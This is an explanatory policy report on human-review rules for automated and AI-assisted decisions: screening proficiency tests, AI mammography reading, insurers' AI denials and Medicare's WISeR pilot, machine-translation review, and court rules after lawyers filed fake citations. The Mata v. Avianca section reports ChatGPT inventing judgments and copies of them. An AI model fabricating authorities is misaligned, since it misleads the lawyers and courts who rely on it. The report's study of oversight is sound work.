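When a patient is diagnosed with a serious abnormality or cancer, the laboratory must also recheck any negative cervical specimens it still has from her previous five years. The screeners can then find out what they missed, which is the kind of feedback Bainbridge thought people needed. Some other reviewers can never get this feedback, such as those at a bank that wrongly refuses the electrician a loan, because the bank will not find out that he would have repaid it.

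Besides these checks, everyone who examines cervical slides has to take a test each year. Under the testing rules in eCFR, it consists of ten slides in at most two hours, with a pass mark of 90%. The consequences of failing get heavier each time:

- After a first failure, the screener takes another ten-slide test within 45 days.
- After a second, she gets extra training, and somebody re-examines all her cervical slides until she passes a 20-slide test.
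- After a third, she must stop examining cervical slides at once. She needs at least 35 hours of further education and a pass on another 20-slide test before she can start again.

*Proficiency Testing Program Requirements*, a page from CMS, the federal agency that oversees laboratories, lists two approved testing programmes, both run by professional bodies. CMS publishes the pass rates.

A ten-slide test can reveal a serious lapse, but it is too short to distinguish a decent screener from a very good one. If every slide counted equally, a screener who judged 80% of slides correctly would pass a ten-slide test about 38% of the time. Her chance of passing at least one of the three tests, and so never having to stop screening, would be about 69%, even if she learned nothing in between. A good screener who is right 95% of the time would fail the first test about 9% of the time. The real scoring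 penalises dangerous mistakes more heavily, which probably makes the test better at catching the worst screeners than this calculation suggests.

Laboratories had to fit automation into these rules long before today's AI. Some devices scan a slide and show the technologist the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, in the College of American Pathologists' magazine CAP Today, describes how the regulators and the College agreed to count this work. Reviewing only the selected areas counts as half a slide, and reviewing them and then examining the full slide counts as one and a half. A screener who sees nothing suspicious all day can therefore screen 200 slides, at 2.4 minutes each. If a quarter of the slides need a full examination, the average slide counts as 0.75 and the limit is 133.

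Another article in CAP Today argued that the limits for machine-assisted screening were too high for most technologists. The devices help people find more abnormal cells, but people who screen faster miss more of them, and the two effects can cancel out. ASCT (2012), a society of cytotechnologists, told a federal advisory committee that the 100-slide rule predates automated screening and asked for flexibility as new technology emerges. Both positions are reasonable, and both support measuring accuracy again whenever the technology changes. New York already requires a laboratory to assess screeners every three months, instead of every six, during their first year with a semi-automated device.

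### Shifts in the control room

A US reactor operator's licence covers only the plant named in it. Under eCFR's *Conditions of licenses*, an operator keeps active status by doing the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter (56 or 60 hours). An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of the work under a qualified operator's direction before returning. Those hours must include a full tour of the plant and every required shift handover, and the plant must certify that the operator has completed them.

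A shift at a well-run plant consists mostly of monitoring, which keeps the operator familiar with the equipment and her colleagues but gives her little practice at handling an emergency. A separate rule, section 55.59 (as reproduced by FindLaw), addresses this lack of practice by requiring each operator to complete a requalification programme that lasts no more than 24 months. The plant develops the programme, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves it. The operator must also pass an annual operating test and a comprehensive written examination, which is due every two years according to an NRC inspection procedure. Gan and Gan note that requalification includes annual practice of specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

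This is the most convincing of the four regimes because each requirement makes up for a weakness in another. An operator who has worked 60 quiet hours can still fail the operating test, and the simulator lets her practise responding to events she may never see on a shift. The regime is also expensive. The United States has only a few dozen nuclear plants, and each can afford a training department. A bank with two loan officers can't do the same, though it could occasionally have them assess old applications without the model.

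The NRC's rule on shifts may not last. Power Magazine reports that a presidential order in May 2025 directed the agency to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The rule was still in force in July 2026.

### Three landings in 90 days

Under section 121.439 of the federal aviation rules, airline pilots may serve only if they have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. They can make these in an approved simulator. They also have to pass regular proficiency checks.

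The rule counts take-offs and landings but sets no minimum for how long the pilot flies by hand. A pilot who switches off the autopilot for a total of five minutes on each of three flights meets the requirement with fifteen minutes of manual flying in three months. Gan and Gan recount that when errors in manual flying increased, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines in 2013 to include more hand flying in their operations and training, but did not require a minimum amount. In 2016 the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who had learned to monitor automation stayed proficient at flying manually. The agency also could not easily find out how often pilots flew manually, because its count of landings did not measure this.

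Evidence from airline pilots supports requiring recent practice. Gan and Gan cite simulator tests of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total experience did. A rule based only on seniority would leave out the better predictor. The tests don't prove that recent practice caused the better flying, since airlines may give more flights to some kinds of pilot than to others.

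But landings may not exercise the skill most at risk. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied the level of automation. Manual skills held up better than mental ones, even among pilots who said they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

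The study compared skills within one small group of sixteen pilots and did not follow them over the years, but it suggests that three landings may exercise the skills that fade least. A rule for AI review could easily repeat this mistake by counting how many credit decisions an officer had confirmed with a click, which would not measure her ability to assess a loan.

### AI in Swedish breast screening

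European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram independently, so they can save a lot of work if AI makes the second reading unnecessary. The largest test of this so far is the Swedish MASAI trial, which recruited 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to standard double reading. For the other half, an AI system scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

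The trial's results on detection, published in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025, favoured the AI group:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

The radiologists who worked with AI found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so the researchers' main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. In results published in The Lancet in 2026, the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the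 trial shows that the AI arrangement is not much worse on this measure, and it may well be better. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra cancers did not come with many more false alarms.

These results are strong, but they come from one region and one AI product. The service also still read half of the trial mammograms without AI, so its radiologists kept practising unaided. They would lose that practice if the service used AI for every woman's mammograms. The trial did not measure how well they could read without AI afterwards.

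The 44% reduction in readings matters because radiologists are scarce. The Royal College of Radiologists' 2024 census put the UK's shortfall at 29% and forecast that it would reach 39% by 2029. Those figures cover radiologists of all kinds, and breast screening in England also relies on specially trained radiographers to read images.

### Fewer readings, fewer qualified readers

A minimum practice requirement becomes harder to meet when there is less work available. England's screening programme expects each reader to interpret at least 5,000 mammograms a year, about ten times the American minimum. The following numbers are hypothetical.

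Suppose a service screens 100,000 women a year and two people read each mammogram. Those 200,000 readings are enough for 40 readers to do the 5,000 each that they need to stay qualified. If AI reduces the number of readings by 44%, the remaining 112,000 are enough for only 22 readers. The other 18 would lose their qualification even though their skill had not declined.

Whether this happens depends on how much each reader read before. If everyone's work falls by 44%, only those who used to read at least 8,929 stay above 5,000. In a badly understaffed service, 20 people who each read 10,000 might now read 5,600, which would keep them qualified and give them more time for every image. In a service where 25 people each read 8,000, an equal share would fall to 4,480, below the minimum for all of them. To keep the others qualified, the service would have to stop giving readings to at least three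 people.

The understaffed service can therefore use AI and meet the practice floor at first, but it will have difficulty keeping a reserve of readers. Its 112,000 readings give at most 22 people enough practice to qualify, including newcomers who are building up their experience. If the AI system fails or the service has to withdraw it, those 22 people would have to do 200,000 readings, or 9,091 each.

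The same problem is less urgent in the United States. Radiologists there must read only 480 mammograms a year, and usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is usually no second reading to drop. It would become urgent if regulators let software clear normal mammograms alone, as the Lithuanian system does with chest X-rays.

### How to keep more readers qualified

One answer is to test readers instead of counting their work. Readers in the British programme already assess sets of 60 difficult cases through a scheme called PERFORMS, which shows them how they compare with their colleagues. If a set includes 20 cancers, it has as many cancers as about 4,000 ordinary screening examinations. With a good test, the 18 readers in the illustration could prove that they are still competent. But readers know when they are taking a test, and that cancer will be far more common in it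 than in their ordinary work. A test also can't replace the daily practice they have lost, so they might pass this year and fail in three years, when the service needs them.

Simulation can provide some of that practice. Screening services have large archives of mammograms with known outcomes, so a reader could assess old images without AI and find out immediately whether she was right. This would be much cheaper than a flight simulator. Gan and Gan cite research in which medical students and doctors learned specific skills better from simulation with deliberate practice than from traditional clinical training. They add that someone has to check, for each task, whether the exercises cover the range of cases seen in routine work.

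Practising on archived cases takes up readers' time. If all 40 readers stayed and each made up the missing 2,200 readings from the archive, they would do 88,000 extra readings, as many as AI had saved. This makes sense only if an archived case is better practice than a routine one. It probably is, because the service can choose cases with more cancers and give feedback at once. With 500 well-chosen cases each, the 40 readers would do 20,000 extra readings, and the service would keep 77% of the saving.

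Services could also pool their work, since digital images are easy to send elsewhere. Suppose ten small services each screen 10,000 women. With AI, each has 11,200 readings, enough to keep two readers qualified, or 20 in total, while together they could support 22. Pooling also gives a small town cover when one of its two readers is ill. But it adds only two readers, because the total number of readings stays the same. The American rule lets several doctors count the same examination, which keeps more of them qualified, but each additional reading uses up some of the time that AI saved.

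The simplest solution is to lower the minimum number of readings. The European Commission's breast cancer guidelines suggest that each reader do between 3,500 and 11,000 a year, though the evidence for this range is weak. With a minimum of 3,500, the service in the illustration could keep 32 readers.

The MASAI figures offer some support for a lower floor, because AI concentrates the cancers in fewer readings. Under standard double reading, about 24 of every 5,000 readings were of mammograms with a cancer that the screening found. With AI, a reader would do 44% fewer readings, or 2,800, and between 15 and 31 of them would show such a cancer, depending on how many of the cancers had a second reader. The upper end is more likely, since the examinations with the highest score got two readings. A reader may therefore see about as many cancers as before, but she sees them with the computer's marks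 on them, and she sees fewer of the normal mammograms she needs to learn what she can safely ignore.

Gan and Gan argue that practice rules should keep people good enough at unaided detection to meet a stated target for as long as help takes to arrive. A regulator taking this approach would first decide what share of cancers readers must be able to find without AI, then measure how much practice they need to keep finding that share. The answer might be 3,000 readings or 7,000, and it might differ between new and experienced readers.

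A regulator could also count an examination only if the reader recorded her own opinion before seeing the AI system's score and marks. This would add little time, because she has to look at the image anyway. Every examination would become unaided practice with some feedback, although the feedback would sometimes be wrong. The recorded opinions would also show how well she reads alone over time. Nobody knows whether this order would keep the gain in cancer detection seen in MASAI, or prevent a decline like the one in the Polish colonoscopy clinics. A screening service could find out by randomly assigning its readers to one order or the other and testing all of them without AI a year later.

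## Insurance denials and machine translation: American health rules that name a profession

Two American health rules define the reviewer by occupation, whereas the rules for mammograms and cervical smears measure how much work the reviewer does. In California, only a doctor or another licensed health professional may refuse to cover a treatment as medically unnecessary, regardless of an AI system's output. A federal rule requires a qualified human translator to check machine translations of important medical texts. The United States has more than a million licensed doctors, but insurers can give them almost no time to consider each refusal. There are far fewer translators, and they are losing work to the machine translation they are supposed to check.

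### Who may refuse treatment in California

Many American insurers require "prior authorisation", meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating a patient. They also review some claims after treatment. California's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since January 2025, covers both kinds of review. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or a licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may make that decision, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

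The wording on competence is older than SB 1120. The bill added a ban on refusals by software, a list of what the reviewer must consider, and several conditions on the software. That software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, the regulator must be able to inspect it, and the insurer must periodically review its accuracy. The California Medical Association sponsored the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Doctors have an obvious interest in making refusals harder, though patients do too.

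The law isn't entirely clear on whether a physician must be competent in the relevant field, because "competent" may describe only the other licensed professionals. On that reading, a dermatologist could deny coverage for chemotherapy. Applying the word to physicians too is more sensible, but even then the law doesn't require a test, a matching specialty or recent practice. A medical director who last treated a patient 15 years ago may still have a valid licence.

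SB 1120 is unusually specific about what an insurer must do when it lacks the right expert. The insurer normally has five business days to decide, or 72 hours if the patient's health is in serious danger. If it can't decide in time because it needs an expert reviewer, it must tell the patient and the treating doctor in writing which expert it will consult and when it expects to decide. The law sets no explicit limit on how long the patient may have to wait for the expert.

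The insurer can approve a request without a doctor. One sentence of the law, read alone, reserves every decision on medical necessity for a licensed professional, but it refers back to a provision that restricts only refusals and modifications. An insurer with too few reviewers must therefore pay for some doubtful treatments or keep patients waiting, and the regulator can fine it for missing a deadline. This gives it a better reason to employ enough reviewers than a bank has under Article 22 of the GDPR.

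### Whether the reviewer needs the same specialty

Other states passed similar laws in 2025. Since September 2025, Texas has banned the firms that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, bars AI from replacing a health professional's role in the decision. Nebraska's, in force since January 2026, only bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a refusal, so a token human review may be enough, as under Article 22. Since July 2026, an insurer's medical director in Arizona must review each medical-necessity refusal individually and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

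These AI provisions do not themselves require the reviewer to share the treating doctor's specialty. Texas provides for a reviewer from the same or a similar specialty only in certain appeals. Illinois is stricter and allows only a "clinical peer" to issue a refusal, meaning someone in the same profession and the same or a similar specialty as those who usually treat the condition. The federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose, fall between the two, requiring expertise appropriate to the service but not an identical specialty.

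A same-specialty rule makes reviewers more likely to recognise an unusual case. But it also shrinks the supply of reviewers, perhaps to a handful in a field such as paediatric neurosurgery. A surgeon who earns a living from an operation may also be too willing to approve it for others. The Medicare Advantage standard seems enough for routine requests. State insurance laws also leave a large gap because they generally don't cover the plans that big employers fund themselves.

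### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many states required insurers' doctors to review medical refusals long before SB 1120. In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported how doctors at the insurer Cigna did these reviews. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 payment requests through a system that flagged mismatches between a test and the diagnosis, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours. At six minutes per case, the time allowed for a proper loan review in the earlier example, the work would have taken 30,000 hours.

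An average this low suggests that doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the files. The Hospitalist reports that one Cigna doctor told ProPublica it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". The reviewers all had medical licences, and many may have been excellent doctors, but their qualifications couldn't help patients whose records nobody read.

Cigna replied that the system was simple technology for matching billing codes, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also said the system never denied anyone care, because patients had already had the treatment. The first point has some force, because if a policy covers a blood test only for certain diagnoses, checking the code takes no medical judgement, and a doctor who spent six minutes on it might add little. But the doctor's review exists for patients whose code leaves out something relevant,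 and a doctor who signs without reading the record can't help them. On the second point, patients may still have to pay for treatment they have already had if the claim is denied.

A later ProPublica investigation examined how Cigna measured its doctors' speed. PNHP, a doctors' campaign group that republished the article, describes dashboards from early 2022 that counted each doctor's cases and gave every task a "handle time". Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took, but Debby Day, who had reviewed claims there for 15 years, said it was the most they were supposed to spend. According to Newser, Cigna called her a "disgruntled" former employee and denied that its policies encouraged refusals. Under either account, doctors who know that their employer counts their cases have a reason to hurry.

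Patients filed a class action in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of the claims but let others proceed. The judge found it plausible that Cigna's plans had promised a decision by a medical director and that the batch process did not provide one, but did not decide whether the reviews were lawful.

SB 1120 would make such a process harder to defend, because it covers reviews after treatment and lists what the reviewer must consider. An insurer must also give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial. But the law sets no minimum time for reviewing each case.

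If regulators enforced real review, the cost alone might stop many refusals. Suppose a doctor's time costs an insurer $150 an hour. A ten-minute review then costs $25, and a 1.2-second one costs five cents. Properly reviewing the refusal of a $20 blood test would cost the insurer more than paying for the test. The mandate would therefore protect patients with small claims even if the doctors were bad at finding errors.

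### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Original Medicare, the government-run part of the health insurance programme for older people, seldom used prior authorisation until January 2026, when its agency, CMS, began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in six states. Six private companies use AI to assess requests for services such as steroid injections in the spine, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. The pilot responds to a real problem with rising spending. Medicare's average spending on each skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to figures from KFF, a health policy research organisation, cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

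As in California, the software may approve a request by itself. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* requires "a human clinician with relevant clinical expertise" to review every refusal but does not define which expertise is relevant. The law firm Reed Smith notes that officials did not clarify the nature or extent of this review when they took questions in July 2025.

The companies receive a share of what Medicare saves, up to 25% according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, a post in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that opposes the pilot. The post adds that CMS's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". If a service costs $800 and the company keeps a quarter of the saving, a refusal that stands earns it $200. Even if one in five refused patients later wins an appeal, the company earns an average of $160 per refusal.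 Jones Day (2025) notes that several states prohibit such payment when commercial plans decide on claims.

To guard against this, CMS audits decisions, cuts the pay of companies that make inaccurate ones, and can remove a company from the pilot. Companies must also process unlimited resubmissions at their own expense, and they earn nothing from a refusal that a patient overturns on appeal. Auditors can compare each decision with Medicare's written coverage criteria, so errors are easier to define here than in lending or hiring. How well these safeguards work depends on how many files CMS audits and whether its auditors read them more carefully than Cigna's doctors did.

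The early results show slow decisions. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS, including reports of long delays and harm to patients. TecnoAndroid's *Medicare, l’IA decide le cure degli anziani*, an Italian account of the records, reports that Virtix, the company in Washington state, had refused 3,233 of 6,096 requests (53%) by the end of March. Decisions were due within 72 hours, but at least one request was still waiting after 83 days. CMS put Virtix on a corrective plan. The company says that it has since cut its average time to 1.18 days and that the plan ended in August.

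Ohio's company, Innovaccer, wasn't ready to start and asked for a postponement. When CMS refused, Innovaccer temporarily set its system to approve every request, which defeated the pilot's purpose during that time. *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, another post in HEALTH CARE un-covered, the newsletter that opposes the pilot, reports that Ohio still had trouble because its portal for submitting requests did not work for months after the launch, and that all six states had problems like Washington's.

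It is harder to tell whether the clinicians catch wrong refusals. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine cites a Washington Post analysis in which Texas approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review. If both figures cover the same requests, reviewers reversed about 58% of the initial refusals, so they weren't simply confirming them. But some of those requests may have succeeded because the treating doctor sent better documents the second time. The figures also don't show how many of the remaining refusals were right.

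HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study that compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the pilot's launch. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%. Hannah Neprash, one of the two researchers, said they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. To find out, CMS could have independent specialists assess a random sample of refusals without seeing what the software or the first clinician concluded.

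TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that CMS plans to add services to the pilot and that Senate Republicans blocked an attempt to end it. EFF argues that a human in the loop is "probably not enough" unless clinicians have time to evaluate requests and authority to override the software. CMS's published requirements cover the clinicians' licence and expertise but set no minimum review time or caseload limit.

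### What counts as a qualified translator

The translation rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination by health organisations that receive federal money, including nearly all hospitals. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. This clearly covers consent forms but may not cover appointment reminders.

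Slator, a news site for the translation industry, reports that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) took a similar position in its earlier rules, accepting automated translation of documents only if a qualified translator had checked it and edited it where necessary. The current rule, from 2024, puts the duty to review into the regulation itself but limits it to the more important texts.

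eCFR's *Definitions* describes a qualified translator as someone who:

- has demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding English and at least one other written language
- can translate "effectively, accurately, and impartially", with any specialised vocabulary, and without changing, omitting or adding anything
- follows generally accepted ethical principles for translators

The definition covers the ability to do the underlying work, which Article 14 of the AI Act leaves out. But the definition requires no licence, certificate or recent practice. The translator must have "demonstrated" proficiency, and the rule doesn't specify to whom, so in practice the hospital or a translation agency decides. The definition also doesn't mention finding a machine's mistakes. A modern system may translate "twice a day" into a fluent sentence that means "every two days", and a reviewer who reads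 only the translation will notice nothing wrong.

If a life is in danger and no qualified interpreter is available, the regulation lets a hospital temporarily rely on another adult, or even a child, to interpret speech. It has no matching exception for written machine translation. A hospital that can't find a translator on a Saturday night could have a qualified interpreter read the English instructions to the patient in her language by telephone. This is probably the safest way to get her home, although she leaves without anything she can reread.

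### Whether anyone enforces the translation rule

The rule was still in force on 20 July 2026. A federal court had struck down parts of the 2024 regulation, but not the provision on translation. The decision concerned gender identity, according to IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026). LeadingAge, an association of care providers, reports that HHS will not enforce the provisions that were struck down.

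The legal support for the rule has weakened, however. Duties to translate rest on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by national origin. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) analyses a new rule under which HHS no longer uses disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without proof of intent, to find discrimination under Title VI. A hospital that hands out unreviewed translations to save money rarely intends to discriminate. The new rule leaves the sentence on machine translation in place, but it may make HHS less inclined to pursue violations. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue under Title VI over unequal effects, so patients depend heavily on HHS to enforce the law.

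HHS still enforces some duties to communicate with patients. In September 2026 it announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over its care of a deaf patient in the emergency department (HHS, 2026). That case concerned disability, and there is no well-known case about an unreviewed machine translation. Unlike a missing interpreter, an unreviewed translation is also hard for the patient to detect, because a patient who can't read English can't compare it with the original.

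### Fewer jobs for translators

The rule also relies on enough people continuing to work as translators. In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) studied how the spread of Google Translate affected translators in 695 local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023. They found that translator employment grew more slowly where people used machine translation more, with about 0.7 percentage points less growth for each extra percentage point of use. They estimate that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have appeared without machine translation.

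The 28,000 figure is an estimate of translator jobs that were never created, not of jobs lost, and employment in the occupation grew over much of the period. Places where people search for translations may differ from other places in ways the comparison doesn't account for. But most of the period came before today's language models, which translate much better than early versions of Google Translate, so the effect may well be larger now.

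Newer figures are consistent with a profession that has stopped growing, though they don't show a collapse. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 75,000 interpreters and translators in 2024 and expected their number to grow by only about 2% over ten years. The Bureau counts the two occupations together, so demand for interpreters could hide a fall in the number of translators. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union that mainly represents writers, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. The union's translators are literary ones, whose work differs from medical translation, and those who had lost work may have been more likely to answer.

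### From translating to correcting

Many of the remaining translators now do "post-editing", which means correcting a machine's draft. Section 1557 requires this work, which takes fewer people than translating from scratch. Suppose a hospital group gives out 24,000 words of translated instructions a day. If a translator can write 2,400 words a day or check 6,000, the group needs ten translators without the machine and four with it. It would need ten again only if the lower cost led it to translate two and a half times as much. That is possible, since many patients now get no written translation.

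Reviewers also tend to accept the machine's choices. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) found that corrected machine translations used simpler language and stayed closer to the original's wording than translations people made from scratch. Simpler wording does no harm in a medical leaflet and may even help, but the result suggests that a machine's draft influences even professionals, who might miss a serious error for the same reason.

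An insurer willing to spend more could fairly quickly hire enough doctors to give each refusal ten minutes, though some of those doctors would spend less time treating patients. A hospital can't do the same if few people have trained as medical translators in the language it needs. Students who see translators losing work have little reason to spend years learning the job, and a rule that covers one part of one industry is unlikely to change their minds.

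### Languages with few translators

The shortage of reviewers is probably worst for the languages where review matters most. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira et al., 2021), bilingual volunteers judged translations of common instructions. The meaning survived in 94% of the Spanish translations but only 55% of the Armenian ones. In one Armenian translation, an instruction to take ibuprofen for pain became an instruction to take an anti-tank missile.

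Systems have improved since then, but the gap between languages has not closed everywhere. *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (Brewster et al., 2024) found that both systems came close to professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese but did worse in Haitian Creole. The systems learn from existing texts, so they are likely to do worse in languages with few translated medical documents, and those languages are likely to have few medical translators too. Hospitals can therefore find reviewers most easily for the languages in which the machine makes the fewest mistakes.

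Becker's Hospital Review's *What the New U.S. Civil Rights Language Access Report Means for Healthcare* reports that the US Commission on Civil Rights also found that health organisations struggle to find qualified interpreters and translators, especially for less common languages, and rely too much on machine translation without clear quality controls. A hospital that has to choose between an unreviewed translation and none may decide that breaking the rule is better for the patient, and it may be right if the text is a simple instruction.

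Hospitals could make better use of existing translators. Written text can go to a translator anywhere, so 50 hospitals with one Armenian-speaking patient a week each could together give one person regular work. Hospitals could also have a translator check a few hundred standard instructions once and reuse them, which would remove most of the routine checking. A translator would still have to review anything a doctor wrote for one patient, such as a change in the dose of a blood thinner, before that patient went home.

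## Lawyers who must verify AI-generated court filings

When lawyers began to file documents written by AI, someone already had to sign every filing and answer for it. Courts therefore didn't have to find reviewers, whereas a hospital must find a translator before it can obey the translation rule. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which applies in US federal trial courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that her legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. A person without a lawyer signs for himself and certifies the same things.

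Judges could therefore demand human review of AI output without waiting for a legislature. They could enforce it by fining the signer, striking out the document or reporting a lawyer to the licensing body. The opposing lawyer also gains by finding mistakes, unlike the staff of the electrician's bank, who gain nothing by finding a wrong refusal.

### Mata v. Avianca

The first well-known case concerned a passenger who sued the airline Avianca for an injury. His lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. Their filing cited at least six judgments that didn't exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and filed what they said were copies of the judgments, which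 ChatGPT had also made up.

In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. LawNext's *Court imposes sanctions on lawyers who filed bogus cases* (2023) reports that they also had to write to their client and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel found bad faith mainly because the lawyers had not admitted what they had done. In *Mata v. Avianca*, he saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, since good lawyers have always had help from junior lawyers, law students and databases. But he found that the two lawyers had abandoned the "gatekeeping role" that existing rules gave them.

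### Orders for AI, and a court that declined to make one

Other judges decided that the existing rules needed reinforcement. By 1 June 2023, three weeks before Castel's ruling, Judge Brantley Starr in Dallas was requiring every lawyer before him to certify either that no AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a human had checked the AI's text. eDiscovery Today's *Mandatory Certification Regarding Generative AI Required by Texas Judge* (2023) quotes his requirement that the check use "print reporters or traditional legal databases", so asking the chatbot whether its cases were real would not count. The Northern District of Texas' *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements* extends the check to paraphrases and legal analysis, but doesn't specify that the checker must be a lawyer.

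Judges elsewhere wrote their own versions. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that the federal judges of western North Carolina required a certificate that AI had not helped prepare the brief. Their 2024 order made an exception for AI built into standard research services such as Westlaw, and let a paralegal do the checking under a lawyer's direction. Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Chicago withdrew his order because he had come to think it was unnecessary and slightly burdensome.

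Starr's own court, the Northern District of Texas, took a different approach in *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024). Since September 2024, a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on its first page, and anyone who files a brief without the disclosure certifies that no AI was used. The rule does not require filers to check anything. In October 2025, a judge sanctioned a Dallas lawyer for violating it by not disclosing AI use, and for breaching Rule 11. Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025) notes that fake citations were not the reason.

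The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court above these Texas judges, considered requiring a certificate much like Starr's. It received thirteen comments, many arguing that lawyers already had a duty to file accurate documents. In June 2024 the court dropped the proposal and posted a notice reminding lawyers of that duty and warning that "I used AI" would be no excuse.

### Three steps in checking a citation

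Checking a citation involves three separate tasks: confirming that the authority exists, that any quotation from it is accurate, and that it supports the point the lawyer cites it for. A citation from the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows how different these tasks are.

John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug crimes and was appealing against an increase in his sentence for leading others. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, then spent six hours working on the resulting draft. The brief stated that the Sixth Circuit had reversed such increases "on similar facts". It cited *United States v. Washington*, 715 F.3d 975, and quoted a sentence from page 985 about people who merely "facilitate" an offence.

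The first step is to look up page 975 in volume 715 of the Federal Reporter's third series, where *Washington* appears. Anyone with access to a law library or a free case-law website can confirm this in a minute.

The second step is to look for the quoted sentence on page 985, which requires the full text and a few minutes, but no legal training. The sentence isn't there, and the judges couldn't find it or anything like it in any other relevant authority.

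The third step is to read the judgment and ask whether it helps Farris. *Washington* hurts his case because the court upheld the increase, and a careful layperson might have noticed that. The brief also cited *United States v. Anthony*, in which the court did set aside an increase for leadership, so someone who looked only at the outcome would have approved the citation. But the court in *Anthony* relied on a narrow point about counting under a different part of the sentencing guidelines, and the defendant had conceded that he was a director and supervisor. The case was useless to Farris, who disputed his role. To see this, the reviewer has to know which part of the rule is in dispute and which part of a judgment decides it.

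Even a reviewer who completes all three steps for every citation will not discover a case that the brief should have cited but didn't. Finding such a case takes knowledge of the field.

### The rules in late 2026

The newest rules differ mainly in how many verification steps they name. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require lawyers to certify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate (Mills, 2026, *AI Regulation Hits Fake Citations Under Florida Rule 2.515*). In June, Connecticut's judges adopted a duty to verify anything that AI produces, including evidence. In October, New York's courts issued a guide that does not require lawyers to disclose AI use but expects them to verify every citation and keep a record of having done so (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys*).

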